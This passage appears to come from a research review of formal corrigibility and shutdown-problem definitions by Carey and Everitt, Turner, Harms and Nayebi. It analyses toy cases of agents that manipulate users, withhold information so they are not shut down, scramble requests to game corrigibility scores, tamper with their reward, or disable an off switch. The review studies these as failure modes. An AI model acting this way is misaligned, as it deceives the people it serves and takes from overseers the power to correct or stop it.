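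Caution makes no difference in this example, because shutdown is always worth 0. Suppose instead that the chatbot moves a user's contacts and diary into its own memory and deletes the originals. Keeping it running is now worth −5 to her and shutting it down is worth −20. She is right not to ask for shutdown, so the chatbot can be perfectly obedient and she perfectly vigilant, yet she is worse off than before. Caution excludes agents that make themselves indispensable like this. But it only constrains the average value of shutdown, so an agent could still trap some users if shutting down would benefit others enough.

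Carey and Everitt also define a weak version of shutdown instructability. It keeps vigilance and caution but requires obedience only to requests that can occur under the agent's policy. An agent that would ignore other requests could meet the weak version but not the full one.

### Why the human benefits

A policy is beneficial if E[U] ≥ 0. The proof that every shutdown-instructable policy is beneficial has four steps:

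1. Take any situation pa in which the agent's policy would leave the human worse off than shutdown. By vigilance she requests shutdown, and by obedience the system shuts down. Her utility is then U_{S=0}.
2. In every other situation, her expected utility is at least E[U_{S=0} | pa], because otherwise it would belong to the first group.
3. Forcing the system off at the end does not change what she knew earlier, so each situation has the same probability either way. Averaging over all of them gives E[U] ≥ E[U_{S=0}].
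4. By caution, E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0, so E[U] ≥ 0.

The proof does not assume that the agent shares or knows the human's goals, but it guarantees only that she does no worse than neutral. A person who always asks for shutdown counts as vigilant, so any obedient and cautious agent is shutdown instructable with her, even though it never does anything for her. Shutdown instructability depends on the particular human as well as the agent, so the same chatbot might be shutdown instructable with an attentive adult but not with a child.

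The definition covers much of the informal idea of corrigibility, but it only partly covers manipulation. Obedience requires the shutdown request to reach the agent, so an agent that left its shutdown button broken would fail. An agent whose subagents kept running after the request would also fail.

### Shutting down without being told

Vigilance requires constant supervision, which is often impractical, so Carey and Everitt define an alternative, shutdown alignment. A policy is shutdown aligned if, in every situation that can arise, the system shuts down with certainty whenever E[U | pa] < E[U_{S=0} | pa], whether or not it was asked to. Almost the same proof shows that any policy that is both cautious and shutdown aligned is beneficial. Every shutdown-instructable policy is also shutdown aligned, by the first step above.

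The respect-and-obey and manipulate-and-invert chatbots are both shutdown aligned, and both have an expected utility of 1/2. Suppose the user's values change so that she cares only about being obeyed, which is worth 1 to her, while being disobeyed is worth −1. The respect-and-obey chatbot now gives her 1. The manipulate-and-invert chatbot always disobeys, so it gives her −1. She would do better by forcing it to shut down, which would match her request half the time and so give her 0 on average.

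Theorem 10 in the paper gives conditions under which a shutdown-aligned policy must also be weakly shutdown instructable:

1. The agent does not always shut down.
2. Its second decision determines whether it shuts down.
3. It is uncertain about the human's values. If there is any chance that she requests shutdown or fails to be vigilant, then whatever the agent has observed, shutdown might still be better for her.
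4. It is cautious.

Manipulate-and-invert fails the third condition because the agent can work out from the inverted request exactly what the user wants. Respect-and-obey also fails it, because when an honest user asks the agent to continue, the agent knows that shutdown would be worse for her. No shutdown-aligned agent that ever receives a shutdown request can meet all four conditions as the paper formally states them, so the theorem is true but covers only agents that never receive one. The first condition implies that the agent sometimes keeps running, and the third implies that shutdown might be better on those occasions, which alignment forbids.

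The informal reasoning behind it is more useful. Suppose an agent must run only when it should, and can learn what a person wants only from her honest request. It then has to leave her able to make that request, and has to follow it. An agent that can find out what she wants in other ways doesn't have this reason to protect and follow her requests, much like the off-switch robot that stops deferring once it has learned enough.

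### How far the result supports Dennis

In Carey and Everitt's version of non-obstruction, the agent must do at least as well for the human as shutdown would after each of a set of changes in her goals and behaviour:

E[U] ≥ E[U_{S=0}].

The inequality is weak both in the paper and in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024), the doctoral thesis that reprints the paper. An obedient agent whose user always wants it off does exactly as well as shutdown, so with a strict inequality that agent would count as obstructive and the next theorem would be false.

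A policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive for all changes that preserve vigilance (Theorem 14). A change preserves vigilance if the human is still vigilant after it wherever she was vigilant before.

One direction follows from the first three steps of the earlier proof. Obedience concerns what happens once a request arrives, so it doesn't depend on why the human makes the request or what she values. Vigilance still holds by assumption. These steps therefore give E[U] ≥ E[U_{S=0}] after the change.

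For the other direction, suppose the agent would sometimes disobey. We can choose a utility function for the human that adds an enormous loss whenever it does and, if necessary, assume she makes the request it would ignore. If vigilance sometimes fails instead, we can choose a utility function that makes the harm in those cases enormous. In both cases, she would be better off shutting the agent down, so the policy is obstructive.

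The theorem partly confirms Dennis's conjecture that corrigibility is the only way to be non-obstructive. In the shutdown problem, a non-obstructive agent must obey and keep the human vigilant. But it need not be cautious, so it can make itself indispensable. Non-obstruction is therefore weaker than shutdown instructability.

The theorem also considers only changes that preserve vigilance, which excludes some that people would want a correctable system to cope with. Suppose a user who enjoyed the chatbot gradually stops enjoying it but keeps talking out of habit. She was vigilant before, because she had no need to ask for shutdown, but now she is not. An obedient chatbot carries on, and she gets −1 instead of 0. Under the theorem, this doesn't count against the chatbot.

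The result also requires a wide range of possible human goals. Turner described an AI that hides from people and leaves them no worse off, which seems to be non-obstructive without being correctable. Under Theorem 14 that AI is obstructive, because one permitted change to people's goals gives them a strong desire to be obeyed, and they cannot get a hidden AI to obey them. Someone who excludes such goals can accept Turner's example and reject Dennis's conjecture, although the person holding the off-switch could reasonably want to be obeyed.

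### How the earlier methods fare

Carey and Everitt used this definition to compare earlier proposals in a single framework. They found that none of the proposals yields shutdown instructability without strong assumptions.

Utility indifference makes an agent choose its first action as if no shutdown request will come. This gives weak shutdown instructability if every such choice happens to leave the human vigilant and the agent able to obey, either request always remains possible, and every available policy is cautious. These conditions nearly assume the conclusion. For example, they exclude any case in which the agent gains by building subagents that ignore shutdown.

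Causal indifference, the approach that Taylor examined, also plans for the case in which a request arrives. The agent maximises

E[R_N | do(H = 1)] + E[R_S | do(H = 0)],

where R_N is its normal reward and R_S penalises it for failing to shut down. It now has a reason to avoid building disobedient subagents, so it is enough that some obedient policy exists. If the optimal policies also ensure vigilance and caution, a large enough penalty yields full shutdown instructability. But an agent that does not care which request it receives also has no reason to keep the human well informed.

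Both kinds of indifference can fail if manipulation increases the agent's reward for reasons other than its effect on users' requests. Suppose flattery earns the chatbot extra reward directly, and also keeps half of the users who want to stop from saying so. The chatbot flatters users even though it has no incentive to change their requests. If half of all users want to continue, and continuing is worth 1 to them and −3 to the rest, the average value is 1/2 × 1 − 1/4 × 3 = −1/4, which is worse than the 0 from shutting down for everyone. The chatbot obeys every request it receives, and all the harm falls on users who would have asked it to stop if it hadn't flattered them.

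CIRL, the framework behind the off-switch game, aims the agent at the human's utility directly. Carey and Everitt prove that a CIRL agent is shutdown aligned under four conditions:

- It knows the human's values by the time of its second decision.
- It controls whether it shuts down.
- The human never requests shutdown unnecessarily.
- The agent knows everything she observed.

Even then, the agent may not be shutdown instructable. Suppose a user is equally likely to want to stop, to talk about music or to talk about sport. Giving her the conversation she wants is worth 1, any other conversation is worth −1, and stopping is worth 0. A manipulative style makes any conversation worth 0.1 more to her, but it also makes her ask for music when she wants to stop, for sport when she wants music, and to stop when she wants sport. An agent that knows this can manipulate her and decode her request,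 which gives an average value of 2/3 × 1.1, or about 0.73. Obeying her without manipulating her gives about 0.67.

If the manipulation actually shifts her request the other way, the agent misinterprets it every time and the average falls to −0.6. The respect-and-obey policy still gives 0.67, because it doesn't rely on a theory of how manipulation distorts what people say. In this example, the CIRL agent has the same goal as the user, but being wrong about one fact makes it worse than having no agent.

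Carey and Everitt propose a fourth method, constrained optimisation. The agent maximises any reward R the designers choose, but only among policies that are obedient, ensure vigilance and are cautious. If at least one such policy exists, the agent's policy is shutdown instructable, because these three constraints are the conditions that define shutdown instructability.

The method bears on the anti-naturality claim because it describes an agent that pursues an almost arbitrary goal as well as it can but never trades obedience for more of that goal. Shutdown instructability therefore doesn't conflict with goal pursuit as such. However, the agent's choice depends on more than its reward. Obedience and caution concern what would happen after events that may never occur, so they constrain whole policies, and a utility function over histories does not always capture them. The anti-naturality claim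 is also partly about how minds work, and the construction doesn't show whether training would produce a planner that treats these constraints as fixed.

### What the definition asks for and what it permits

Vigilance and caution both refer to U, the human's true utility function. To run constrained optimisation exactly, designers would need to know U, but then they could build an agent that maximises it, and there would be much less need for instructions. Carey and Everitt acknowledge this, noting that a corrigible system was supposed to help people even if its utility function contained errors, so an algorithm that takes the true one as an input is not a satisfactory solution. Nayebi similarly objects that relying on an explicit human utility baseline limits practical use and leaves open how to specify a good reward function.

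The definition can still serve as a target for methods that don't require U. Carey and Everitt suggest having AI advisers debate a plan's merits, training an agent to explain its plan's consequences, and using interpretability tools, which examine a system's internal workings, to detect lies. For caution, they suggest penalties that favour small or reversible effects, such as attainable utility preservation. But they expect some existing methods to fall short, because vigilance must hold with probability 1. Carey later wrote that researchers still needed a theory of how to assure vigilance, and especially how to give an AI an incentive to tell its overseer everything she needs to know.

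Approximations would also weaken the guarantee. An agent that maximises R subject to an imperfect test of vigilance will favour policies that score well on R and pass the test, even if they pass only because the test is flawed. Soares and colleagues raised the same concern about penalties for deception.

Obedience does not refer to U, but it requires a definition of shutdown, which Soares and colleagues had already found hard to write. Turning a system off does little if it has handed its work to other agents. Carey and Everitt write that, ideally, the agent would stop influencing the world and responsibly return control to the user.

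Even a perfect implementation would permit some manipulation. Carey and Everitt describe an agent that cures cancer but also manipulates a person into giving it more computing power. If the cure is worth 100 to her and the manipulation does her 30 worth of harm, keeping the agent on is worth 70, so a vigilant person does not shut it down. She would rather have the cure without the manipulation, but the definition compares keeping the agent on only with shutting it down. The more useful an agent is, the more harmful manipulation the definition permits. The agent may even manipulate her into being vigilant, if it does enough good to make up for that.

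They also argue that a cautious agent that ensures vigilance cannot use threats, deception or withheld information to avoid shutdown. This is too strong for withheld information. Suppose shutdown is worth 0 to an agent's overseer, and the agent's project is equally likely to be worth 12 or −10 to her. The agent knows which but doesn't tell her. Given what she knows, the project is worth 1 on average, so she can let it run and still count as vigilant. If the agent had told her, she would have stopped the project whenever it was worth −10, for an average of 6. The agent has avoided every shutdown she would have ordered by keeping quiet, yet it is still shutdown instructable if it would obey any request. This is possible because vigilance only requires her to act correctly on the evidence she has, even if the agent hasn't given her enough to correct it well.

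## Measuring how much the human can change the agent

Shutdown instructability is a binary property of a policy, and it concerns a single request to stop. People will often want to redirect an agent instead of stopping it, and some agents allow this more than others. Turner and Harms have each tried to define corrigibility as a quantity. Turner measures how much a person's policy determines the agent's later policy, and Harms measures how much the person's actions bring about what that person values.

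### Bits of influence

Turner's *Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility* (2021) returns to the three-letter environment of his incoherence proof. He wanted an agent that people can send to A or B to count as more corrigible than one they can send only to A. His model is a game in which a human and an AI can change each other's policies. Each time step has three parts:

1. Both players act on their current policies.
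2. A transition function T gives the probabilities of the next state, based on the current state and both actions.
3. A policy modification function f gives each player's next policy, based on that player's current policy, the state and both actions.

Neither player controls T or f, which are facts about the environment. If a programmer types new instructions at a working terminal, f maps her keystrokes to a new policy for the AI. The game does not require either player to maximise anything.

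The policy-modification corrigibility of an AI, from the present time t to a later time n, is

max I(π_H at time t ; π_AI at time n),

given the current state and the AI's current policy. The maximum ranges over all probability distributions on the set of policies the human could think of and follow. I stands for mutual information, the number of bits by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

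I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X), where H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y).

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the AI's later policy before anyone learns the human's policy, and H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards.

Suppose the human can send the agent to any of the three letters. If her three policies are equally likely, H(Y) is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Learning her policy removes all of this uncertainty, so the agent scores 1.58. An agent that disables the correction ends up with the same policy whatever hers is, so it scores 0.

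In Turner's original environment, people always send the agent to A. An agent that accepts this correction also scores 0, because only one later policy can result. The measure therefore can't distinguish an agent that accepts the only available correction from one that prevents it. If people could also leave the agent with its old policy, two policies could result and the agent would score 1 bit.

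### Whether it separates correction from manipulation

In Turner's worked example, a human and an AI paint the walls of a room red or blue. The human can enter a new policy for the AI at a terminal, and the AI can switch the terminal off. The AI can also force a colour, or try to manipulate the human, with some chance of success. Successful manipulation determines the colour regardless of what she does and cancels any change she was making to the AI's policy.

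The same kind of manipulation lowers the score in the three-letter case. Suppose the agent's old policy is to go to A, and half the time it manipulates the human into leaving that policy in place. If she tries to send it to B or C, she succeeds only half the time, so the score falls from 1.58 bits to 0.58. Persuasion does not lower the score, because Turner assumes that she has policies that ignore persuasion if she tries.

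This works because the designer of the example labelled some actions as manipulation and gave them the power to override the human. A reader objected that a real application would need a definition of manipulation, and that the AI could use any method the definition left out. Turner replied that he was only proposing a measurement.

Even with the dynamics fixed, a high score does not mean that the AI does what the human asks. If she gets B when she asks for A, C when she asks for B, and A when she asks for C, her policy still completely determines the agent's policy, and the score is still 1.58. Turner mentions a similar case where the AI does the opposite of what she specifies. He also points out that an AI could kill her just before making the change she asked for and still score highly.

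The measure includes influence that the human doesn't know she has. Suppose the agent chooses its destination based on which of three doors she uses to enter the building. Her policy includes her choice of door, so the agent scores 1.58 even if she thinks she has no control over its destination.

### Which human policies count

The score depends on which policies the human could think of. Turner accepts that an AI is more corrigible by this measure when the people around it are smarter. A forum user, tailcalled, in *tailcalled comments on Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility*, describes an AI that locks a person in a box with a computer that gives her full control over the AI if she types the right password. She can type any password, so if typing the right one counts as a policy available to her, the AI is highly corrigible. Excluding that policy seems right, but tailcalled thought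 it would be hard to say what makes a set of human policies reasonable.

Another reader suggested replacing the sharp boundary with a scale on which a policy becomes less accessible as the expected effort of finding and adopting it rises. The same reader also objected to counting policies at all. Suppose there are 10³⁰ good AI policies and 10⁵⁰ bad ones. An AI that lets people choose any good policy scores about 100 bits, while one that lets them choose any bad policy but no good ones scores about 166. The reader thought the measure should give some weight to the changes people might want.

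An agent can also score higher by stopping the human from changing her mind, because the measure counts only the effect of her present policy. Suppose she sends the agent to one of the three letters today. By tomorrow she has a 50% chance of having reconsidered, in which case her new choice is equally likely to be any of the three. An agent that accepts today's correction and then disables its terminal scores 1.58 bits for tomorrow. An agent that stays open to correction scores only 0.33, because its policy tomorrow depends less on what she wants today.

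A person with a memory can look to the AI like someone whose policy keeps changing, so tailcalled asks whether the AI should be corrigible only to her starting policy or to each later one as well. Putting the measure into a utility function also requires either picking a value of n or adding up the scores for many values. In tailcalled's view, neither adding up over time nor using only the starting policy is a great solution.

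### What an agent would do to raise its score

The more serious objections concern an agent that tries to maximise the measure. Such an agent would try to let people change its policy, but an important change might stop it from finding more ways for them to change it. According to tailcalled, it would therefore start by offering changes that make no difference, such as changes to how it would react in situations that will never arise. If there are 20 such situations with two possible reactions each, control over those reactions is worth 20 bits, while control over where the agent actually goes is worth 1.58 bits. Turner had noticed the problem, but thought it would disappear if people could enter any policy they liked, since restricting them to trivial changes would then lower the score.

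The agent could also offer control on terms that nobody would accept. Because the measure takes a maximum over distributions of human policies, the agent's responses to policies people would never adopt count in full. One of tailcalled's examples is an AI that will do whatever you ask as long as you enter its eternal torture chamber. This AI scores highly even though it can expect never to have to obey.

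Turner accepted these points but said that they were tangential to his purpose, which was to think about what corrigibility is. He said the measure captured only part of corrigibility, and added a note to the post saying that it did not propose a solution. The post already described the measure as hard to calculate and "definitely not safe for a smart AI to optimize against".

tailcalled's *Stop button* instead proposes rewarding an AI for a causal connection between what people want and what happens. The AI is scored on what it would do if people tried to stop it and on what it would do if they didn't. Each case is imposed regardless of the AI's behaviour, so it gains nothing by manipulating people.

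In *Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility*, tailcalled concedes that the method probably doesn't extend beyond a one-bit stop button, and credits the argument for this to Soares. Suppose designers train an AI to order food for a meetup. They choose a food at random, have people ask for it, and reward the AI for delivering it. The AI respects requests because they are evidence of the chosen food. In real use, people object to a dish just after the AI suggests it. After a few such cases, the AI may conclude that its suggestions cause what people say. It would then no longer treat their words as evidence of a chosen food, and would have no reason to respect them.

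### Harms's measure of power

Harms uses a different quantity, the power of the principal, who is the person to whom the AI should be corrigible. In a 2024 series of posts, Harms argues that corrigibility should be an AI's only goal and tries to define this goal mathematically. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) describes the goal as empowering designated people to guide, correct and control the AI.

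Harms represents a person's values as a function v that scores outcomes. Her values affect her actions, but they may also show in other ways, such as her body language. For an environment x, which includes the AI's behaviour, her power is

power(x) = E[v(d)] − E[v(d′)].

Here v and v′ are two sets of values drawn independently from a fixed distribution Q. In the first term, she acts on v while everything else about her reflects v′, and d is the outcome. In the second term, her actions also reflect v′, and d′ is the outcome. Both outcomes are scored according to v. The difference is what she gains by acting on v instead of v′ while everything else about her stays the same.

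His example is Queen Alice, who values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders her favourite 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time.

- If her servants bring what she ordered 70% of the time and each other food 15% of the time, her meal is worth 44.5 on average. If she acted on random values instead, each food would be equally likely and the average would be 13.3. Her power is about 31.
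- If her servants always bring what she ordered, her meal is worth 70 and her power rises to about 57.
- If they read her body language and bring her favourite whatever she orders, her power is 0, because her orders make no difference.

An AI that forced her to order pizza would also reduce her power to 0, since her order would no longer depend on her values. The formula for power averages over all the values she might have, weighted by Q. Harms uses a fixed Q that favours simple value functions. If Q followed people's actual values, an AI could raise its score by making those values more random.

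An AI's policy π then gets a score for empowerment, which is the expected power under π minus the expected power under a null policy π₀ that does nothing. An AI that maximised this score alone would have no objection to brainwashing, so Harms multiplies it by a second factor:

corrigibility(π) = empowerment(π) × sim(P(V | π), P(V | π₀)).

P(V | π) is the distribution of the principal's actual values if the AI follows π. The function sim compares this distribution with the one under the null policy, and ranges from 0 if the two distributions don't overlap to 1 if they are identical.

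With this score, the AI handles a simple version of the shutdown problem. Even if it knows that the principal wants it to shut down, it waits for her command, because shutting down early would leave it unable to respond to any other command. It protects her ability to express what she wants, and shuts down when she tells it to. But this version has only one command, so the AI does no useful work before receiving it.

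### Faults that Harms saw in 2024

Harms labelled the result "faux" corrigibility. He was sure that the formula was wrong and suspected that it had faults he couldn't see.

The similarity factor penalizes the AI for changing the principal's mind, even when the principal would welcome the change. Suppose that if the AI does nothing, there is a 90% chance that an operator will value speed most and a 10% chance that she will value safety most. An honest discussion of past accidents would make the two equally likely. Sim then falls from 1 to 0.6 under one measure that Harms suggests, which is based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions. Even if the discussion also raises empowerment from 40 to 50, the overall score falls from 40 to 30, so the AI avoids the subject. Harms adds that such an AI might brainwash people to undo changes of mind it had caused.

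A reader pointed out that the same factor prevents the AI from defending its principal against manipulation by others, since the defence would make her values differ from what they would have been without the AI. Harms agreed, and thought it would help to compare the AI's policy with doing nothing only at the present moment, so that the comparison would not include years of outside influence.

The formula also contains nothing to keep the AI safe when its model of the world is wrong, make it warn the principal about results she hasn't foreseen, or guide it if she dies. Extending the formula over time creates more problems. If the AI maximises its average score over all time steps, no number of later orders can cancel an early order to make paperclips. The AI may also refuse to shut down or spend resources, because the principal might want something else later. Harms proposed giving most of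 the weight to the present.

### The minus sign

In 2025, Harms reported a much worse fault. He had worried in the original series that an AI might increase power by lowering the second term, but had not realized how much it could increase power this way.

Suppose the AI can tell both what the principal values and what she is asking for through her actions. Q gives equal weight to three sets of values, each assigning 10 to a different one of the letters A, B and C and 0 to the other two. The AI can also wreck everything, which is worth −10 under all three. An obedient AI always goes to the letter she asks for. A treacherous AI obeys if she asks for something she doesn't want, and wrecks everything if she asks for what she wants.

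| AI | First term | Second term | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient | 10 | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| Treacherous | 3.3 | −10 | 13.3 |

In the second term, the principal's actions always match her values, so the treacherous AI always causes a disaster, and subtracting the resulting −10 adds 10 to its score. In the first term, her actions and values match only a third of the time. But real people usually ask for what they want, so in practice the higher-scoring AI would almost always cause the disaster.

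Yudkowsky and Fallenstein had warned about this danger of negative signs. Harms considered two repairs. Dropping the second term makes the obedient AI score best in this example, but if the principal's words are ambiguous, the AI may do what people typically want, or gather power until she clarifies them. The other repair redraws her values in the second term so that they no longer match her actions. This also favours the obedient AI here, but it complicates the formula and keeps the minus sign. Harms recommended discarding the formula, except as a cautionary example.

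Harms found the fault while working through a toy problem at a reader's request. As far as he knew, no other researcher who read the series had noticed it. Few people had checked the mathematics closely. He still thinks corrigibility is the best single goal, but he now expects it to be harder to reach by gradual correction. A small improvement in behaviour might require a completely different design, and developers may run out of visible faults to fix long before an agent is reliably corrigible.

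### Whether such an agent would be coherent

The two measures often disagree. The next table gives both for agents in the three-letter example, with the same values as before. Turner's game does not include the principal's values, so his score treats them as fixed and varies only what she asks for.

| What the agent does | Turner's measure | Harms's power |
|---|---|---|
| Goes where she asks | 1.58 bits | 6.7 |
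| Always goes to A | 0 bits | 0 |
| Goes to B if she asks for A, C if she asks for B, A if she asks for C | 1.58 bits | −3.3 |
| Reads her mind and ignores what she asks | 0 bits | 0 |
| Wrecks everything if she asks for what she wants, otherwise obeys | 1.58 bits | 13.3 |

An agent that maximises either quantity can rank all its policies consistently, but the ranking need not satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. For example, an agent that goes where the human asks and one that shifts each request by one letter both score 1.58 bits. If a hidden coin toss decides which rule applies, each request has two equally likely results and the score drops to 0.58 bits. An agent that maximises Turner's measure is therefore indifferent between the two rules but strictly prefers either one to a coin toss between them, which violates Independence. No utility function over histories can produce this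 ranking, because the expected utility of the coin toss would be the average of the expected utilities of the two rules.

The similarity factor (sim) in Harms's formula can cause the opposite violation. Suppose that if the AI does nothing, the operator is equally likely to value speed or safety most. One form of brainwashing makes speed 90% likely, and another makes safety 90% likely. Each lowers sim to about 0.69. If the AI tosses a coin to choose between them, the overall distribution is again even, so sim is 1, the same as if the AI had not manipulated her. If all three policies give her the same power, the AI strictly prefers the coin toss to either form of brainwashing alone.

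Despite these violations, the agents could avoid erratic behavior and sure losses by choosing a whole policy at the start and keeping to it, as Thornley's resolute agents do. Harms, like Holtman, regards corrigibility itself as compatible with the axioms, because outcomes can include history.

Scoring the relationship between a human and an agent avoids the conflict in Turner's incoherence proof. If the human can choose among several corrections, an agent that maximises Turner's measure scores 0 if it disables them all or manipulates her into a particular one. The agent therefore has a reason to avoid both, and designers don't have to balance the rewards for different letters.

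The agent would still not be corrigible in the informal sense. It could score well by scrambling the person's requests or offering her trivial choices. If its score adds up over time, it also has a reason to stop her from shutting it down, because it values her future influence and she has many ways to change a running agent but few ways to change one that is off.

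## Nayebi's no-go result and ranked utilities

Turner and Harms each tried to express corrigibility as a single quantity. In 2025, Nayebi argued that a single reward cannot secure it. He offered a proof that no reward of a certain kind meets all five shutdown-button desiderata, then proposed an agent with five utilities, ranked by priority, that is meant to meet them.

### Three special elements

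Proposition 1 concerns an agent that maximises a discounted sum of rewards in a partially observable MDP, where the agent cannot see the state directly and acts on its beliefs about it. The environment has three special elements:

1. A shutdown action, OFF, leads to a state that gives a reward of 0 for ever.
2. A tampering action, REWIRE, permanently replaces all later rewards with a constant r̄, which is more than twice the largest genuine reward.
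3. Some states are catastrophic for people but still give the agent a positive reward, because the reward is only a proxy for what people want.

According to the proposition, no reward function makes the agent meet all five desiderata in every environment of this kind. The proof compares discounted total rewards. Suppose the warehouse robot earns at most 1 per step, γ is 0.9 and r̄ is 3. A lifetime of work is then worth at most 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, OFF is worth 0 and REWIRE is worth 30, so the robot never switches itself off while it has useful work to do, and it tampers with its reward as soon as it can. For the third element, the proof adds a resource that gives r̄/2 per step (1.5 here), which the robot can reach only through a catastrophic state. If reaching it takes one step, the route is worth more than 13.5, so the robot prefers it to ordinary work. In a January 2026 talk, Nayebi called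 the result basically a formalisation of the paperclip maximiser argument.

The result depends on these elements, and each is open to question. OFF is the robot's own action, and the model has no operator or button. A robot that declines to switch itself off when nobody has asked it to does what the third desideratum requires. Designers could also give a negative reward for working after a button press. The robot would then choose OFF, unless it could choose REWIRE instead.

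The proof therefore depends mostly on tampering, which benefits only an agent that seeks a high reward signal regardless of what produces it. An agent that judges the future by its present reward function, like Holtman's, gains nothing from REWIRE. The catastrophe step also needs an environment without tampering, since a robot with both options would tamper to get the 30.

### Five utilities and their weights

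The positive result uses a one-round version of the partially observable off-switch game, in which each side may have private information. As before, the assistant can act at once, switch itself off or wait for the human's decision, and it can also send her a message. It maximises

U_A = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅.

The table describes the five utilities, with a set of weights for a worked example.

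| Utility | What it scores | Range | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| U₁, deference | 1 for waiting, −1 for acting or switching off | −1 or 1 | 7 |
| U₂, switch access | Minus any change in the expected chance that the switch works | −1 to 0 | 5 |
| U₃, truthfulness | 1 if every sentence in the message is true, −1 otherwise | −1 or 1 | 4 |
| U₄, low impact | Minus the average change in a set of auxiliary utilities | −1 to 0 | 3 |
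| U₅, task | How useful the result is | −B to B | 1 |

U₄ adapts attainable utility preservation (AUP) to an agent that is unsure what state it is in. Let b∅ be the agent's beliefs about the next state if it does nothing, and b′ its beliefs after its own move and the human's reply. With k auxiliary utilities u⁽ⁱ⁾, each between 0 and 1, the penalty is

BeliefAUP = (1/k) Σᵢ |E_b∅[u⁽ⁱ⁾] − E_b′[u⁽ⁱ⁾]|.

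In the first version of the paper, the world stayed exactly as it was if the agent did nothing. In the 2026 workshop version, Nayebi lets people keep acting and the environment keep changing while the agent does nothing, so the agent receives no penalty for changes that would have happened anyway.

The weights must decrease from α₁ to α₅ and satisfy three conditions. Here c_min is the mildest possible impact penalty, written as a negative number.

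- α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅
- α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅
- α₄ > (2B/|c_min|)α₅

If B is 1 and c_min is −1, the right-hand sides are 6.5, 2.5 and 2, so the weights 7, 4 and 3 are large enough. An assistant that waits scores at least 7 + 0 − 4 − 3 − 1 = −1, even if it lies, has the largest possible impact and does the task as badly as possible. An assistant that acts or switches itself off scores at most −7 + 0 + 4 + 0 + 1 = −2, which is at least 1 lower. If the assistant waits, it scores at least 7 when it tells the truth and at most 4 when it lies. If it waits and tells the truth, it scores at least 10 with no impact and at most 9 if it incurs the impact penalty.

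The comparison between waiting and acting does not depend on how the human replies, so Nayebi's assistant waits however bad the human's judgement is. This avoids the result in the original off-switch game, where the robot stops deferring to a person who errs too often, but it also means the assistant would wait for the toddler in the self-driving car.

### Steering people with true statements

U₃ measures whether each sentence is true, not what the message leaves out or what the human will conclude from it. Nayebi acknowledges in the proof that a truthful message can omit crucial information. Once it has satisfied the higher-ranked utilities, the assistant chooses the truthful message with the best expected task score, given how the human is likely to respond.

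Suppose the warehouse robot asks to clear away some boxes. Its task utility assigns 1 to clearing them and 0 to being switched off. This is a mistake because the boxes are a customer's order. The robot can truthfully tell the operator that the boxes have been there for three weeks, or that they carry a customer's label.

| True statement | Chance she approves | U_A if no auxiliary utility covers the boxes | U_A if one does |
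|---|---|---|---|
| "Three weeks" | 0.9 | 11.9 | 9.2 |
| "Customer's label" | 0.1 | 11.1 | 10.8 |

If no auxiliary utility covers the boxes, the robot misleads her by mentioning the three weeks and leaving out the label, even though everything it says is true.

In the workshop version, Nayebi answers that U₄ blocks true but misleading statements that lead towards irreversible outcomes. The last column tests this with a single auxiliary utility, worth 1 while the boxes are in place and 0 once they are gone. If the operator approves, the robot now loses 3 and gains 1, so it mentions the label. But it would have the same preference if the boxes were rubbish and she wanted them gone, and it would then look for a true remark that made her refuse. The low-impact term makes the robot steer her towards refusal instead of approval. Since a refusal switches the robot off, it is now trying to cause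 its own shutdown, which the third desideratum forbids.

The proof does not account for this because it assumes that some truthful message always brings the impact penalty to 0. But the penalty depends on both the message and her reply, and if the proposed action has an impact, only a refusal avoids the penalty. The proof similarly sets U₂ to 0 whenever the assistant waits. But if the proposed action is to repair a broken off-switch, her approval raises the chance that the switch works, and U₂ penalises a rise as much as a fall.

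A weighted sum also reproduces a strict ranking only when the mildest violation of one utility outweighs the largest possible gain in those ranked below it. If an action can shift the auxiliary average by as little as 0.01, α₄ must exceed 200, and the three weights above it must be larger still. Nayebi suggests rounding the penalty up to fixed steps or ignoring impacts below a threshold. Rounding up penalizes a trivial side effect as much as a full step, while a threshold leaves small harms unpenalized.

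### Learned utilities and repeated rounds

Designers would have to learn these utilities from data, so Nayebi bounds the effect of errors. Failure means that the assistant doesn't wait, lies, or incurs an impact penalty. Let ε_model be the largest error in the learned U_A over all histories, and ε_ctrl the amount by which the assistant's planning falls short of the best policy. Then

Pr(failure) ≤ (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃)(ε_ctrl + 4ε_model),

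where the Δs are the margins by which waiting, truthfulness and low impact win. In the example they are 1, 3 and 1, so errors of 0.01 each allow a failure probability of up to 12%. The abstract speaks of utilities learned to a small mean-squared error, but the theorem needs a small error on every history. A learned utility can be accurate on average and badly wrong in a few unusual cases, and a capable optimiser may seek out those cases.

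In the first version, Nayebi called the framework "implementable" and suggested ways to measure each utility in a language model, such as fact-checking for U₃. In the workshop version, Nayebi says the framework is not a ready-made solution for current language models.

A further theorem covers T rounds, with rewards discounted by γ per round. It also covers subagents, but only because Nayebi defines the action that creates them so that they inherit the same five utilities. The proof requires every margin to exceed 2B_max γ/(1 − γ), where B_max is α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅. In the example, B_max is 20, so γ must be below 1/41. Whatever the weights, γ must be below 1/9, because Δ₃ is always less than α₄, and α₄ is less than a quarter of B_max. An agent must therefore give the next round less than a ninth of the weight it gives the present one. Nayebi states instead that suitable weights allow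 any γ below 1/3 when c_min is −1, and proposes clipping rewards for higher values of γ.

Some such limit is unavoidable because the assistant earns points for deference in every round it keeps running. With the example weights, it earns 11 for a round of truthful waiting. Suppose the operator is about to shut the assistant down for good, after which it scores 0, and a single unapproved action would permanently disable the off switch.

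- Accepting shutdown earns 11 now and nothing later.
- Disabling the switch earns −7 − 5 + 4 − 3 = −11 now and 11 in every later round.

Over a long enough run, the robot disables the switch if γ is above 2/3. Replacing the weights with a strict ranking would not prevent this, because the robot would still give up one round of deference to gain many more.

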